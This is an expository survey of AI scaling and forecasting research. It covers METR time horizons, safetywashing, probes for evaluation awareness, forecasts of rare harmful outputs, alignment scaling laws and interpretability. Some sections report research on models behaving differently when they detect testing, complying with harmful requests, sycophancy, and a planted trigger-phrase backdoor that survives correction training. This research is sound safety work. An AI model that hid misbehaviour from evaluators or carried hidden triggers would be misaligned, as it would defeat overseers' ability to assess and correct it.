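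The ordinary benchmarks correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average, so by this measure the first three were no more distinct from general capability than a typical math or reasoning test. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" to present such gains in capability as progress on safety.

How a benchmark is scored can matter as much as its topic. A well-calibrated model is right 70 percent of the time when it is 70 percent confident. Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, which had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy on MMLU. Another measure, which isolates the gap between confidence and accuracy, had a correlation of only 0.20.

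When a benchmark correlates highly with general capability, its score adds little to what the developer already knew from the model's capability. The benchmark still has some value, since a model that repeats fewer misconceptions is safer in at least that respect. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge track capability more closely than tests of how models tend to behave do, but they advise measuring the correlation each time. The figures describe chat models from 2024 or earlier, and a developer who trained specifically against flattery could change the result in the last row.

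### Measuring tasks in human time

An ability of 2.65 means little to most people. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead measures difficulty by how long a task takes a human expert. Most of its tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can check the results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

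1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks. For each task, it averages the times of those who succeed, using the geometric mean. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the agent's results:

chance of success = σ(s × (log horizon − log human time))

The 50 percent time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent. The equation has the same form as Ho and colleagues' equation, with human time in place of estimated difficulty. If the equation uses natural logarithms, s is 1 and the horizon is two hours, the agent has an 80 percent chance of success on a 30-minute task, 67 percent on a one-hour task and 20 percent on an eight-hour task.

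The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works, which is usually much shorter. It also doesn't show how widely an agent's success varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

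The time a task takes humans is an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly increased between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Moving from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

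### How the 2025 trend held up

In March 2025, METR reported that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. According to a review of METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the horizon was two seconds for GPT-2 and 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That is a 1,500-fold increase in six years, or a doubling every 6.8 months.

Ho and colleagues note that the METR paper also identified a possible speedup in 2024, to a doubling every four months. The table projects both rates forward from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50 minutes in February 2025.

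| Model and date | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 1.5 hours | 2.4 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 2.7 hours | 6.7 hours | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra, reported November 2026 | 6.7 hours | 32 hours | About a work week |

The long-run trend in the length of tasks AI can complete predicted much slower progress than occurred, while the faster trend predicted it well. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives the latest doubling time as about 3.6 months. But forecasters could not tell from the curve which rate to use. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* wavers between the two and guesses 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. The work week in Faisal's title is close to that higher figure.

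Another post, *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, predicted that growth in time horizons would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of compute spending. METR's November figures don't show a slowdown yet.

A separate measure, the time horizon for tasks that models solve without writing out their reasoning, exceeded its forecast by even more. Researchers using data up to April 2026 expected it to pass 7 minutes by 2028, but *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that the model's horizon is probably already 15 to 40 minutes.

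Part of the speedup could come from the uneven scale that Fithian found, because a small improvement can quickly take a model from 3 minutes to 30. But that probably doesn't explain all of it, because the pace also nearly doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, on Ho and colleagues' ability scale, which doesn't use human times. This evidence is only suggestive, since their method for detecting accelerations falsely detected one in 38 percent of simulations that had none.

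METR's time horizons are less certain than their growth rate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied how the analysis treats the time humans take to complete tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. The growth rate could still be wrong if METR's more skilled workers attempted the harder tasks, and the available data were not enough to rule this out.

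### When the tasks ran out

METR's original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). In January, METR (2026) introduced a larger set with 31 tasks of at least eight hours, but it had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. In May, it added results for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. When a model solves nearly every task, its results provide little evidence of the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50 percent.

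In November, METR published a new version that added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model with a one-week horizon on tasks that a program can check therefore may not have one on research that requires judgment.

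OpenAI's internal figures support the same conclusion. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from Epoch AI's index with the lengths of tasks OpenAI's models handled in the company's own work. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer. This is stronger evidence against a common reading of the time-horizon chart than against METR's own view, since METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work.

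### A model ahead of its trend

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave selected organizations access so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index, most of which test whether a model can exploit known flaws. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the linear trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

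People who saw no gap between the two models were often looking at an earlier version of Mythos Preview, or at benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum. Newer and harder benchmarks showed the difference. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the UK AI Security Institute, also found a clear improvement, especially on simulated attacks with many steps.

The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. In May, 21 organizations recorded 262 percent more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had provided up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if used as heavily. In curl, a heavily checked code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and reported four others that were not real. Epoch AI concludes that the advance in exploiting flaws was large, while the practical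 gain in finding them is unclear.

Whether Mythos Preview broke a trend depends on what the trend is plotted against. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, argues that it did not, given its larger size and the time that had passed. In his view, the real break was that developers could increase model size again.

### What lies behind the dates

Dates, like barometers, can predict without causing anything. The charts therefore answer few what-if questions, such as what would happen if chip supplies shrank or a company stopped scaling up. To answer those, researchers have to estimate how much each input contributes. Ho and colleagues tried this with a simple equation:

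ability = k log F + b

F is training compute, and b represents the quality of the training methods. From three families of Llama models, they estimated that k is about 0.17 with natural logarithms. Doubling compute would add 0.12 units of ability, about as much as the overall trend adds in two and a half months. They also estimated that b rises by 0.3 units a year. If training compute had stopped growing, progress would have slowed from 0.55 units a year to about 0.3, assuming methods kept improving at the same rate. By the same estimate, the compute needed for a given ability falls about sixfold a year, which is a problem for any rule with a fixed compute threshold.

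These answers are rough because estimates of progress at fixed compute range from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, and the equation assumes that better methods help small and large models equally. The assumption that methods would keep improving is doubtful too, because researchers need compute for the experiments that improve them.

The inputs also matter more for some abilities than for others. Zhang and colleagues found that pretrained models were already close to the best scores that further training achieved at the same compute on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but far below them on difficult math and instruction following. A slowdown in the later stages of training would therefore probably affect math scores much more than knowledge scores, and averaging the scores into a single index would hide this difference.

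AI is now one of the inputs to AI progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November, estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (as summarized in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. If that is right, restricting how a company uses its own models would slow the trend, which plotting capabilities against dates could not have shown. Outsiders can't easily check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

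## Scaling trends in safety-relevant behavior

Most of the curves so far describe what models can do. Safety also depends on how models use their abilities, for example whether they refuse a dangerous request or act the same way in a test as in ordinary use. Researchers have begun to fit scaling curves to this behavior, but the results are less orderly than those for loss, partly because researchers haven't agreed on how to measure it.

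### Telling a test from ordinary use

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. A model with this ability could behave well only during tests, and the results would then be a poor guide to its behavior in use. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) reported that evaluation awareness rises as a power law in model size. They read it from a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers:

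1. They used 203 short questions with contrasting answers, such as whether the model is aware of undergoing an evaluation. At each layer, they subtracted the average activations for ordinary use from the average activations for testing. The difference is a direction in the space of activations.
2. They gave the model 400 other prompts, some typical of tests and some of ordinary use, and measured how far each prompt's activations lay along that direction.
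3. They calculated the AUROC, which is the chance that a random test prompt scores higher than a random ordinary one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. For each model, they reported how far the best layer's AUROC was from 0.5.

The 15 models had between 0.27 and 70 billion parameters and came from the Gemma 3, Phi-3, GPT-OSS and Llama 3.1 families. The ten that the paper names are five sizes of Gemma 3 and one or two models from each of the other families. The paper gives no exponent for the power law, which can't hold indefinitely because the distance from 0.5 can never exceed 0.5.

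Chaudhary and colleagues also tested Qwen 2.5 models but left them out of the main analysis. Qwen's scores did not rise with model size and peaked in unusual layers. The researchers suspected that Qwen had seen test questions during training, as others had reported for different benchmarks. They may be right, but the exclusion removed a model family that did not follow the scaling law.

*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) used nearly the same method on 11 models from three families, including six sizes of Qwen 2.5.

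| Family | Parameters (billions) | Best layer's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32 | 0.711, 0.791, 0.792, 0.690, 0.754, 0.730 |
| Gemma 2 | 2, 9, 27 | 0.756, 0.660, 0.586 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1, 3 | 0.873, 0.694 |

Qwen's score rises, falls and partly recovers, while Gemma's falls steadily. Manek also tested whether the models had memorized the 400 prompts. Given the first 60 percent of a prompt, no model came close to reproducing the rest, and these prompts were less predictable to every model than similar ones. Simple memorization therefore probably doesn't explain Qwen's scores.

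When Manek asked the models directly whether a prompt came from a test, the Qwen model with 3 billion parameters was right 47.5 percent of the time, even though it had the highest score in its family.

### How pooling can create a trend

Suppose three developers each release two models. The first developer's models have 1 and 3 billion parameters and score 0.62 and 0.60. The second's have 8 and 14 billion and score 0.70 and 0.68, and the third's have 30 and 70 billion and score 0.78 and 0.76. Each developer's larger model scores lower than its smaller one, but a line fitted to all six points rises with size, because the developers with larger models also differ in their data or training methods.

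The pooled line would still help someone guess an unfamiliar model's score from its size. But it would give the wrong answer about the effect of a change, such as the third developer making its model larger. Ruan and colleagues avoided this problem in their work on benchmarks by giving each model family its own constants.

Pooling can't be the whole reason the two studies disagree, because pooling Manek's 11 models still gives the opposite trend, with a correlation of about −0.55 between score and the logarithm of size. The studies used different generations of Gemma and Llama, which may account for some of the difference. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) found another cause, the wording of the prompts that define the direction.

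Noël wrote six descriptions of a test and six of ordinary use, and presented the same tasks with each of the 36 possible pairs. Across four Qwen 2.5 models, the correlation between score and model size ranged from −0.99 to 0.94, and was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. One description of a monitored trial gave a correlation of 0.94 when paired with one of an agent partway through a job, and −0.82 when paired with one of a private chat.

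A correlation across four models could easily be noise, but the slopes were fairly repeatable when Noël measured them on separate halves of the prompts. Two other model families also showed both positive and negative correlations, though most pairs were positively correlated.

Another problem with the 400 prompts is that those labeled as tests are multiple-choice questions, while the others are real user requests. A program that only counted words separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.993, so a direction could score well by detecting the format. When Noël shuffled the labels used to define Manek's directions, the resulting directions still reached 70 to 116 percent of the published scores for four Qwen models.

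The 2025 trend held up better in Noël's reanalysis. Correcting for the choice of the best layer lowered the correlation between model size and score from 0.60 to 0.56. Noël could not apply the stricter test with shuffled labels, because it would have required running all 15 models again. Even at 0.60, size accounts for only about 36 percent of the variation in scores.

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) measured detection through the models' answers instead, asking 37 open models to classify 500 chat transcripts as tests or real use. AUROC rose by only about 0.07 for every tenfold increase in size, while training a model to follow instructions added 0.05 to 0.17 within a family. When they varied format and purpose separately, some of the better detectors dropped to chance, including a Gemma 2 model that fell from 0.676 to 0.508.

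Nayan and colleagues also compared several measures of evaluation awareness, and only one of the 15 correlations between them was statistically significant. "Evaluation awareness," like "in-context learning," seems to cover several things that need separate scaling curves.

Even a reliable curve for how well models detect testing would not show how they act on what they detect. On a set of harmful requests, 35 models complied 18.0 percent of the time on average. Telling them that a grader would assess the response lowered this to 13.2 percent, and telling them that the situation was real lowered it to 12.2 percent. If the models behaved better only when they thought someone was testing them, the second statement should not have lowered compliance.

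### Forecasting rare failures

A developer may test a model on thousands of prompts and then serve billions, so a failure too rare to appear in testing can still occur in use. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolated over the number of prompts instead of model size. They started from each prompt's elicitation probability, p, the chance that one response to that prompt shows a given behavior. A prompt the model nearly always refuses may still have a p of one in a thousand, so it provides information even if no failure occurs.

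To forecast the worst prompts in a large deployment, they used extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as the worst flood in a century. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues converted p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and assumed that the highest scores follow the pattern called a Gumbel tail. If S is the share of prompts that score above ψ, then in this tail

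log S = aψ + b

where a is negative. They fitted a and b to the ten highest scores in the test sample. One prompt in n has S = 1/n, so its forecast score is −(log n + b)/a.

This makes −log p fall as a power law in n, the number of prompts. Krajewski and colleagues fitted the same form to benchmark accuracy, using compute instead of n. Suppose one tested prompt in 100 has a p of at least 0.001 percent and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 0.1 percent. Then −log p shrinks by 40 percent with each tenfold increase in n.

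| How rare the prompt is | −log p | Elicitation probability, p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 11.5 | 0.001% |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | 1.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 2.5 | 8.3% |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions involving 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest p, the probability of one specific harmful text, among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4, a factor of about 250.

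The direction of the error also matters, because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. The Gumbel method's forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the simpler method. Errors were much smaller in a more realistic test on one model, where p was the share of sampled responses containing a key piece of harmful information. The average error was 0.17, a factor of about 1.5. The method also worked fairly well for multiple-choice questions about seeking power or resisting shutdown.

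All these tests assumed that deployment prompts come from the same distribution as test prompts. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method on toxic prompts written by real users, forecasting the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all 11 models they tested. Schwarzer and Niekum write that this can happen because the tail curves upward instead of following a straight line, or because deployment includes a rare kind of prompt that the test sample lacks. If one prompt in a hundred million makes a model comply with a request it should refuse, a sample of a million will probably contain no such prompt, but ten billion will contain about a hundred.

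*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable forecasts on 7,725 harmful queries, 25 paraphrases each of 309 originals. It split the queries at random, so paraphrases of the same originals appeared in both the test sample and the simulated deployment, and the test sample was unlikely to miss a whole kind of query.

No method of extrapolation can recover information that the test sample does not contain, so Schwarzer and Niekum changed the models instead. They trained a password-guarding model to make its worst failures follow the line fitted to a small sample. The training reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60 and also lowered the worst-case risk.

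For more common failures, a developer can measure the rate directly. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) describes how to do this before release by replaying past conversations with users, letting the new model write the next response, and counting the failures. OpenAI registered predictions for 20 kinds of undesirable behavior in GPT-5.4 Thinking. Among behaviors whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the method predicted the direction of change 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for a baseline built from deliberately difficult prompts. The method extrapolates very little, which probably helps explain its success. But as *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes, it becomes less precise when failures are rare enough.

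### Safer plans, or more plans that work

A safety score can rise with model size even if larger models are hardly more careful. In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) had language models write plans for robots. In one task, a robot must put down a knife while a child is nearby. Leaving the knife on the table achieves the goal but is dangerous, while putting it in a drawer is safe. The models are given the facts of the situation but no list of dangers. A program then checks each plan.

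The researchers compared 18 open models with 3 to 671 billion parameters on 1,044 difficult tasks, using three measures:

- *Feasibility*, the share of plans that achieve the goal, rose by 26.8 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size.
- *Safety*, the share that achieve the goal without danger, rose by 12.0 points.
- *Safety intention* rose by 4.5 points. It is the share of plans that avoid danger whether or not they work, and the program measures it by supplying whatever each step needs to run.

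Safety rose at 0.45 of the rate of planning ability, or feasibility (95 percent confidence interval 0.34 to 0.55). Across all 23 models, including five proprietary ones, safety nearly equaled feasibility multiplied by safety intention. If every model avoided danger in 45 percent of its plans regardless of size, safety would rise at exactly 0.45 of the rate of feasibility. The open models' safety intention ranged from 38 to 57 percent, so most of their gain in safety came from making more plans that worked. The safety score therefore partly tracks capability, as do several of the benchmarks that Ren and colleagues examined.

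The slopes combine results from Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models, some of which reason before answering, so they don't isolate the effect of size. Reasoning raised one DeepSeek model's feasibility score by 47.8 points without adding parameters. The trend also fails for three proprietary reasoning models, which had safety intention scores of 71 to 81 percent. Zhang, Qu and colleagues calculate that an open model following the trend would need about 200,000 trillion parameters to reach the top score. A proprietary model had already reached it, so something other than size must matter a great deal. The developers have not published enough about how they trained these models to show what that is.

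### The cost of correcting a fault

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) measured how much extra training it takes to bring the rate of a fault below a fixed level. If this training compute grows as N^α, where N is the number of parameters, an α below 1 means that compute grows more slowly than model size. With an α of 0.60, correcting a model ten times larger takes only about four times as much compute.

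Canale analyzed public data on Pythia models trained to resist adversarial attacks, then ran new experiments on Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The intervals in the table are adjusted for the number of analyses in each study.

| Fault to correct | Exponent α | Interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability to adversarial attacks | 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.89 | Grows more slowly than the model |
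| False answers | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | Grows more slowly than the model |
| Risky stated dispositions, such as seeking power | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | Grows more slowly than the model |
| Sycophancy (agreeing with the user's stated view) | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | Undetermined |

A fault can become more common as models grow without becoming clearly harder to correct. Before correction, the share of answers that agreed with the user's view rose from 61 percent in the smallest Qwen model to 96 percent in the largest, but the number of examples needed to correct this tendency did not clearly rise with size.

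Canale also planted a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular phrase triggers. When the training examples included the trigger, at most 256 were needed to remove the backdoor at every model size. When they did not, the backdoor survived 4,096 examples at four of five sizes. A curve for correcting known faults may therefore be a poor guide to correcting hidden ones.

### Choosing the analysis in advance

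Researchers who fit a scaling curve must choose the models, the measure, the range of sizes and how to treat outliers. If they choose after seeing the results, they can easily favor a clean trend without meaning to. Preregistration means publishing these choices beforehand. Canale registered the models, the targets, the treatment of runs that never reached a target, and the rule for a verdict. Under that rule, the resources needed to reach a target count as growing more slowly than the model only if the exponent's whole interval lies below 0.9, and as growing faster only if it lies above 1.1. Without the rule, sycophancy's exponent of 0.89 could have been read as a favorable result.

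Preregistration also made later changes to the plan visible. The registered plan included only one sycophancy run at 72 billion parameters. That run needed far more examples than the runs on smaller models, suggesting a sharp rise at the largest size. Canale added two more runs, reported them as a deviation from the plan, and found that the apparent rise came from the first run alone. With all three runs, the exponent was 0.83, still undetermined.

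Canale separated the registered tests from checks devised after the results were known, and one of those checks weakens the verdict on false answers. The target registered in advance was a false-answer rate of 10 percent, and the largest model started much closer to it, at 12 percent, than the smallest, at 53. When the target was instead to halve each model's own starting rate, the exponent rose to 0.57 and the verdict became undetermined. Canale then registered a repeat of two tests on another model family, Qwen3. Both verdicts held, though the one on dispositions depended on the smallest model.

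Noël's paper gives an example of the temptation. In an early version, a test of whether the slopes kept their sign had a threshold of 0.75, and the result was 0.70. Noël then switched to a threshold that considered only the steepest slopes, which reversed the verdict on the same data. The final paper discloses this and no longer relies on that test.

Preregistration alone would not have settled the dispute over evaluation awareness. A researcher who registered one of Noël's 36 pairs of descriptions at random would have had a 58 percent chance of finding that awareness rises with size in Qwen 2.5 and a 42 percent chance of finding that it falls. Noël estimates that a sound comparison between models needs about nine or ten pairs, even under favorable assumptions.

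## Predicting new behavior from a model's internals

Researchers can test a mechanistic account the way they test a curve, by checking its predictions about behavior nobody has yet observed. Most tests so far have used interventions. To check their account of how a network adds numbers, for example, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the network and measured how much its performance fell. Such experiments show what a part does on the inputs tested, but users usually care more about how the model will behave on untested inputs.

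*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an intervention that would not show whether a model is biased. A model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and picks the masculine form, *el doctor*. Suppose that one neuron causes this choice, and that in the training text every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron could stand for "doctor," which would make the model biased, or for "male," which would not. Switching it off would remove the masculine form in both cases. To find out which it stands for, researchers would have to try sentences about men who aren't doctors.

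### Which rule did the network learn?

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to judge whether strings of brackets were valid. Two rules fitted the training strings equally well. The counting rule accepts any string with as many closing brackets as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires each closing bracket to come after the bracket it closes. Both rules accept "(())" and reject "((()", but only the counting rule accepts ")(". The researchers kept strings that only the counting rule accepts out of the training data, then tested the models on 1,000 of them.

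Every network classified at least 99 percent of familiar strings correctly, but they disagreed widely on the unfamiliar ones. Sixty-six accepted all the unfamiliar strings, as the counting rule requires, and 28 rejected at least 90 percent of them, which is close to what the nesting rule requires. Another 18 classified them by the first bracket alone. These 18 can't have done the same with familiar strings, because they would have misclassified half of the invalid ones.

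To predict how a network would treat unfamiliar strings, Li and colleagues examined its attention heads on familiar strings only. A string violates the nesting rule at any position where, counting from the left, closing brackets outnumber opening ones. In some networks, a head at the end of the string gave every violating position either more attention than all the other positions or less. If a head did this on at least 80 percent of the relevant strings, the researchers predicted that the network would follow the nesting rule on unfamiliar strings.

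Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96 percent of those with such a head rejected more than half of the unfamiliar strings. The forecast missed about a third of the networks that rejected more than half, because some followed the rule without such a head.

The researchers then disabled the pattern by forcing every head to spread its attention evenly. This should have weakened the nesting rule if the heads were carrying it out, and it did in networks with heads that always favored violating positions. But a more common type of head favored whichever positions matched the last one, violating or not. Networks with these heads followed the nesting rule *more* closely once the pattern was gone, which means that in them the pattern had been suppressing the rule it predicted.

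This reversal appears when the heads are sorted by their behavior on unfamiliar strings. When the researchers sorted them by their behavior on familiar strings, the only information a forecaster would have, disabling attention tended to weaken the nesting rule for both types. A quarter of the heads that matched the last position on familiar strings favored violations on unfamiliar ones. Disabling attention also lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percent on average, and its effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings were weakly correlated (0.24). An experiment on familiar data can therefore be a poor guide to what part of a model does on unfamiliar data.

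The forecast relied on a correlation, as a falling barometer predicts a storm. Li and colleagues suggest that the suppressing heads may be side effects of learning the nesting rule, or useful parts that malfunction on unfamiliar strings. They argue that predicting behavior is worthwhile even when the pattern used to predict it doesn't cause it.

A similar correlation held in 79 networks that turn English statements into questions, a task on which networks can learn to move the wrong verb. Of the networks that mostly moved the right verb, 85 percent had attention heads that focused on the main clause's auxiliary verb, and 76 percent of all networks with such heads mostly moved the right verb. Disabling the heads changed the results by less than one percentage point.

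### Which answers can be trusted?

Causal role mattered more when Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, predicted whether one model's individual answers were correct. They used a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and five tasks whose mechanisms other researchers had at least partly identified. Suppose that the model has to say whether an item's price lies between two limits, and that one step in its mechanism compares the price with the lower limit. The researchers' method, counterfactual simulation, works as follows:

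1. Using familiar questions, they locate the activations that hold the result of this comparison.
2. They run the model on an unfamiliar question, such as one with lira signs instead of dollar signs, and copy those activations.
3. They insert the copy into the model's runs on several familiar questions that it answers correctly.
4. If the answers change as the mechanism implies, the model probably made the comparison properly on the unfamiliar question, so they predict that its answer there is right.

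They compared this method with two simpler ones. One used the model's confidence, the probability it gave to its own answer. The other used a probe, a simple classifier trained to recognize right and wrong answers from the activations, without regard to what those activations do. The table shows AUROCs for telling right answers from wrong ones. For confidence and probes, it shows the best version tested.

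| Task | Change to the input | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price between two limits | New currency sign | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Completing a sentence with the right name | New language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Recalling facts | Different examples in the prompt | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| MMLU exam questions | Distracting text | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Following an instruction | Reworded prompt | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.77 |

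Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten settings tested. Its advantage came from predicting well even when the inputs changed. On familiar price questions, a probe scored 0.96 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.91, but the probe's score fell to 0.63 when the questions used a new currency sign.

The method requires someone to have worked out the mechanism first. The gain on MMLU may have been small because its questions range from law to algebra, and the only mechanism the researchers could use was the model's handling of the multiple-choice format. Counterfactual simulation also runs the model on the new question, so it evaluates an answer the model has already given. Li and colleagues' forecast is more demanding in this respect because it uses no unfamiliar inputs.

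The two studies seem to disagree about whether causes matter because they compared different things. Li and colleagues compared many networks, and training can make a rule and an attention pattern appear together even if the pattern doesn't produce the rule. Huang and colleagues compared answers from one network, where activations that the network doesn't use for the task can easily stop correlating with correctness when the inputs change.

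Huang and colleagues found that, within one network, better predictions of an intervention's effects generally went with better predictions of whether the model's answer was correct. However, some activations in early layers had strong, predictable effects but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes those early steps properly whether or not it gets the final answer right.

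Understanding a mechanism should also help researchers find inputs on which a model will fail. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 example from Wes Gurnee and colleagues, who studied a model's attention patterns on a counting task and used them to work out a specific way the model could go wrong. Gurnee's group then built a "visual illusion" to test their account.

### A contest on mathematical reasoning

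*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest designed to test such forecasts on much stronger models and harder problems. AIMO is the AI Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for models that solve olympiad-level problems. In each case, entrants are given a problem, a model that solves it and a type of change to the problem. They must predict whether the model will still succeed after such changes or fail on most of the altered versions.

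The organizers write each problem as a template with a program that calculates the answer, so they can generate new versions and check the model's answers automatically. For example, one template is a triangle problem in which the model must find the length of a segment, and the organizers can change the side lengths. They planned to use 150 problems for training and 30 unpublished ones for the final test. With at least eight models, that makes about 240 test cases.

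The organizers tried two simple methods on an 8-billion-parameter model. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. A probe on the activations at the end of the problem was right 58 percent of the time, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so it may be little better than guessing. A classifier based on the model's confidence as it reasoned was right 69 percent of the time, with a margin of error of about 10 points. Neither method relies on a known mechanism, so entrants who have one can use these scores as a baseline to beat.

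The contest can only include changes that the organizers know how to generate, and a developer could test those by running the model on the altered problems. Forecasts from internals would be most valuable for changes that nobody has anticipated or knows how to simulate. Success in the contest would be indirect evidence that forecasts work for those changes too.

### Directions for character traits

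A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as assertiveness. Developers can use it to monitor, strengthen or weaken the trait. Since 2025, researchers have also used persona vectors to predict how further training will change a model's character. If the training examples lie farther along the direction for flattery than the model's usual answers do, training on them should make the model more flattering. A developer could remove those examples before training.

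Researchers usually extract these vectors while the model is acting as its default assistant. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that the same trait had a different direction when models were prompted to adopt other personas, and that the differences affected how well the vectors worked for monitoring and control. A forecast based on the default character may therefore become less reliable as training moves the model away from it. Noël similarly found that directions for evaluation awareness depend on the wording of the prompts that define them.

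The vectors may still help audit finished models. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) uses them on open models because prompting alone does not reveal which behaviors a model hides or resists.

### Proving a minimum accuracy

A good enough explanation of a network can support a mathematical guarantee about its performance. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They found that each network's single attention head gives more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copies whatever it attends to. The largest number therefore usually gets the highest score.

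There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs, so a computer can establish the exact accuracy by trying them all. Understanding the network allows a much shorter proof. For example, the network's structure guarantees that if it is right on certain simple inputs, which contain at most three different numbers, it is also right on many others, so the computer only has to check the simple ones. The table gives averages over the 151 networks.

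| What the proof uses | Operations | Proved minimum accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every possible input, no explanation | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 99.9% |
| The separate paths through the network | 3.4 × 10⁷ | 95.3% |
| The full explanation of the mechanism | 2.1 × 10⁶ | 70.2% |

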